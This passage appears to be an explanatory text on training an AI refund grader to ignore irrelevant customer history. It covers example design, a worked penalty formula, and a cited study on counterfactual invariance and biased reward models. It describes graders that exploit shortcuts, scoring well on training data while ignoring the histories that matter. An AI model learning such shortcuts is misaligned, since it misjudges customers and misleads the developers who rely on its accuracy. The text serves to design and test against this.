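| Bought 5 days ago, played for 1 hour | Not shown | Approve |
| Same | No incidents | Approve |
| Same | Two abusive messages to staff | Approve |
| Same | Banned for cheating in a different game | Approve |
| Same | Banned for cheating in this game | Deny |
| Bought 40 days ago, played for 30 hours | Each of the five histories above | Deny |

The first three rows train the grader to ignore abuse of staff. But a grader that approves everything would also fit those rows, so the developer needs the second request too. Every history appears once with each request, so a bad record doesn't always accompany a bad request.

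Suppose the developer leaves out the fifth row, because the aim is to stop the grader using people's records against them. In the nine remaining examples, the verdict depends only on the request. A grader that ignores the history gets all nine right, so training won't correct it. In use, it will refund banned cheats whose purchases are recent enough. If the developer left out the fourth row instead, a grader could learn to deny anyone with a ban and still get every example right.

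Even with all ten examples, a grader that ignores the history gets nine right. It could therefore score 90% overall and still miss every case where the history matters. The developer should measure accuracy on those cases separately and probably include more of them in training.

A penalty for changing the score can cause the same failure if the developer applies it to the wrong pairs. Let $a$ be the grader's approval score for the recent purchase with a clean history and $b$ its score with a ban in this game. The correct values are 1 and 0. If the developer wrongly penalises the difference between them, training minimises

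$$(1-a)^2 + b^2 + \lambda(a-b)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$, so the penalty makes the grader less confident in an honest customer and more lenient towards a cheat. It should apply only to pairs whose histories should make no difference to the grade.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this selective approach works, although the researchers trained the model that writes the answers instead of the grader. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needed the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either was acceptable. When they trained on a mixture of pairs but applied their fairness objectives only to the invariant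 ones, responses to the dependent pairs stayed as good. The agnostic label would suit discretionary refunds, where reasonable staff might disagree about whether the history should count.

Demir and colleagues also show how to compensate for a biased reward model without retraining it. Their reward model gave identical responses different scores depending on the race or gender in the prompt. In their most successful method, they swapped words such as "she" and "he" so that responses to both versions of a prompt could be scored under the same version. They then trained the model that wrote the responses to make the average scores match. This slowed the growth of bias during training but didn't stop it. The equivalent for past behaviour would be to score answers written after a clean history and after a bad one under the same history. Answers that mention their history would need extra care,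 because they might make no sense under the other one.

For earlier scores, a developer could reuse the three prompts from the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, including earlier scores above the pass mark as well as failing ones. A grader trained on random earlier scores will learn to ignore them altogether, which is right if the rules exclude them. If the shop wants the grader to use a reliable reviewer's opinion, the training set needs real earlier scores and correct verdicts that someone has established independently.

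The developer should also vary the wording and position of the histories, and keep some kinds of misconduct out of training for use in testing. A grader that ignores abusive messages but still marks down customers for an old payment dispute has learned to ignore only a particular phrase or offence. The test set should also include new kinds of relevant history, such as an unpaid balance when the policy excludes accounts that have one. A grader that ignores irrelevant history but fails these cases may have learned to ignore the whole record.
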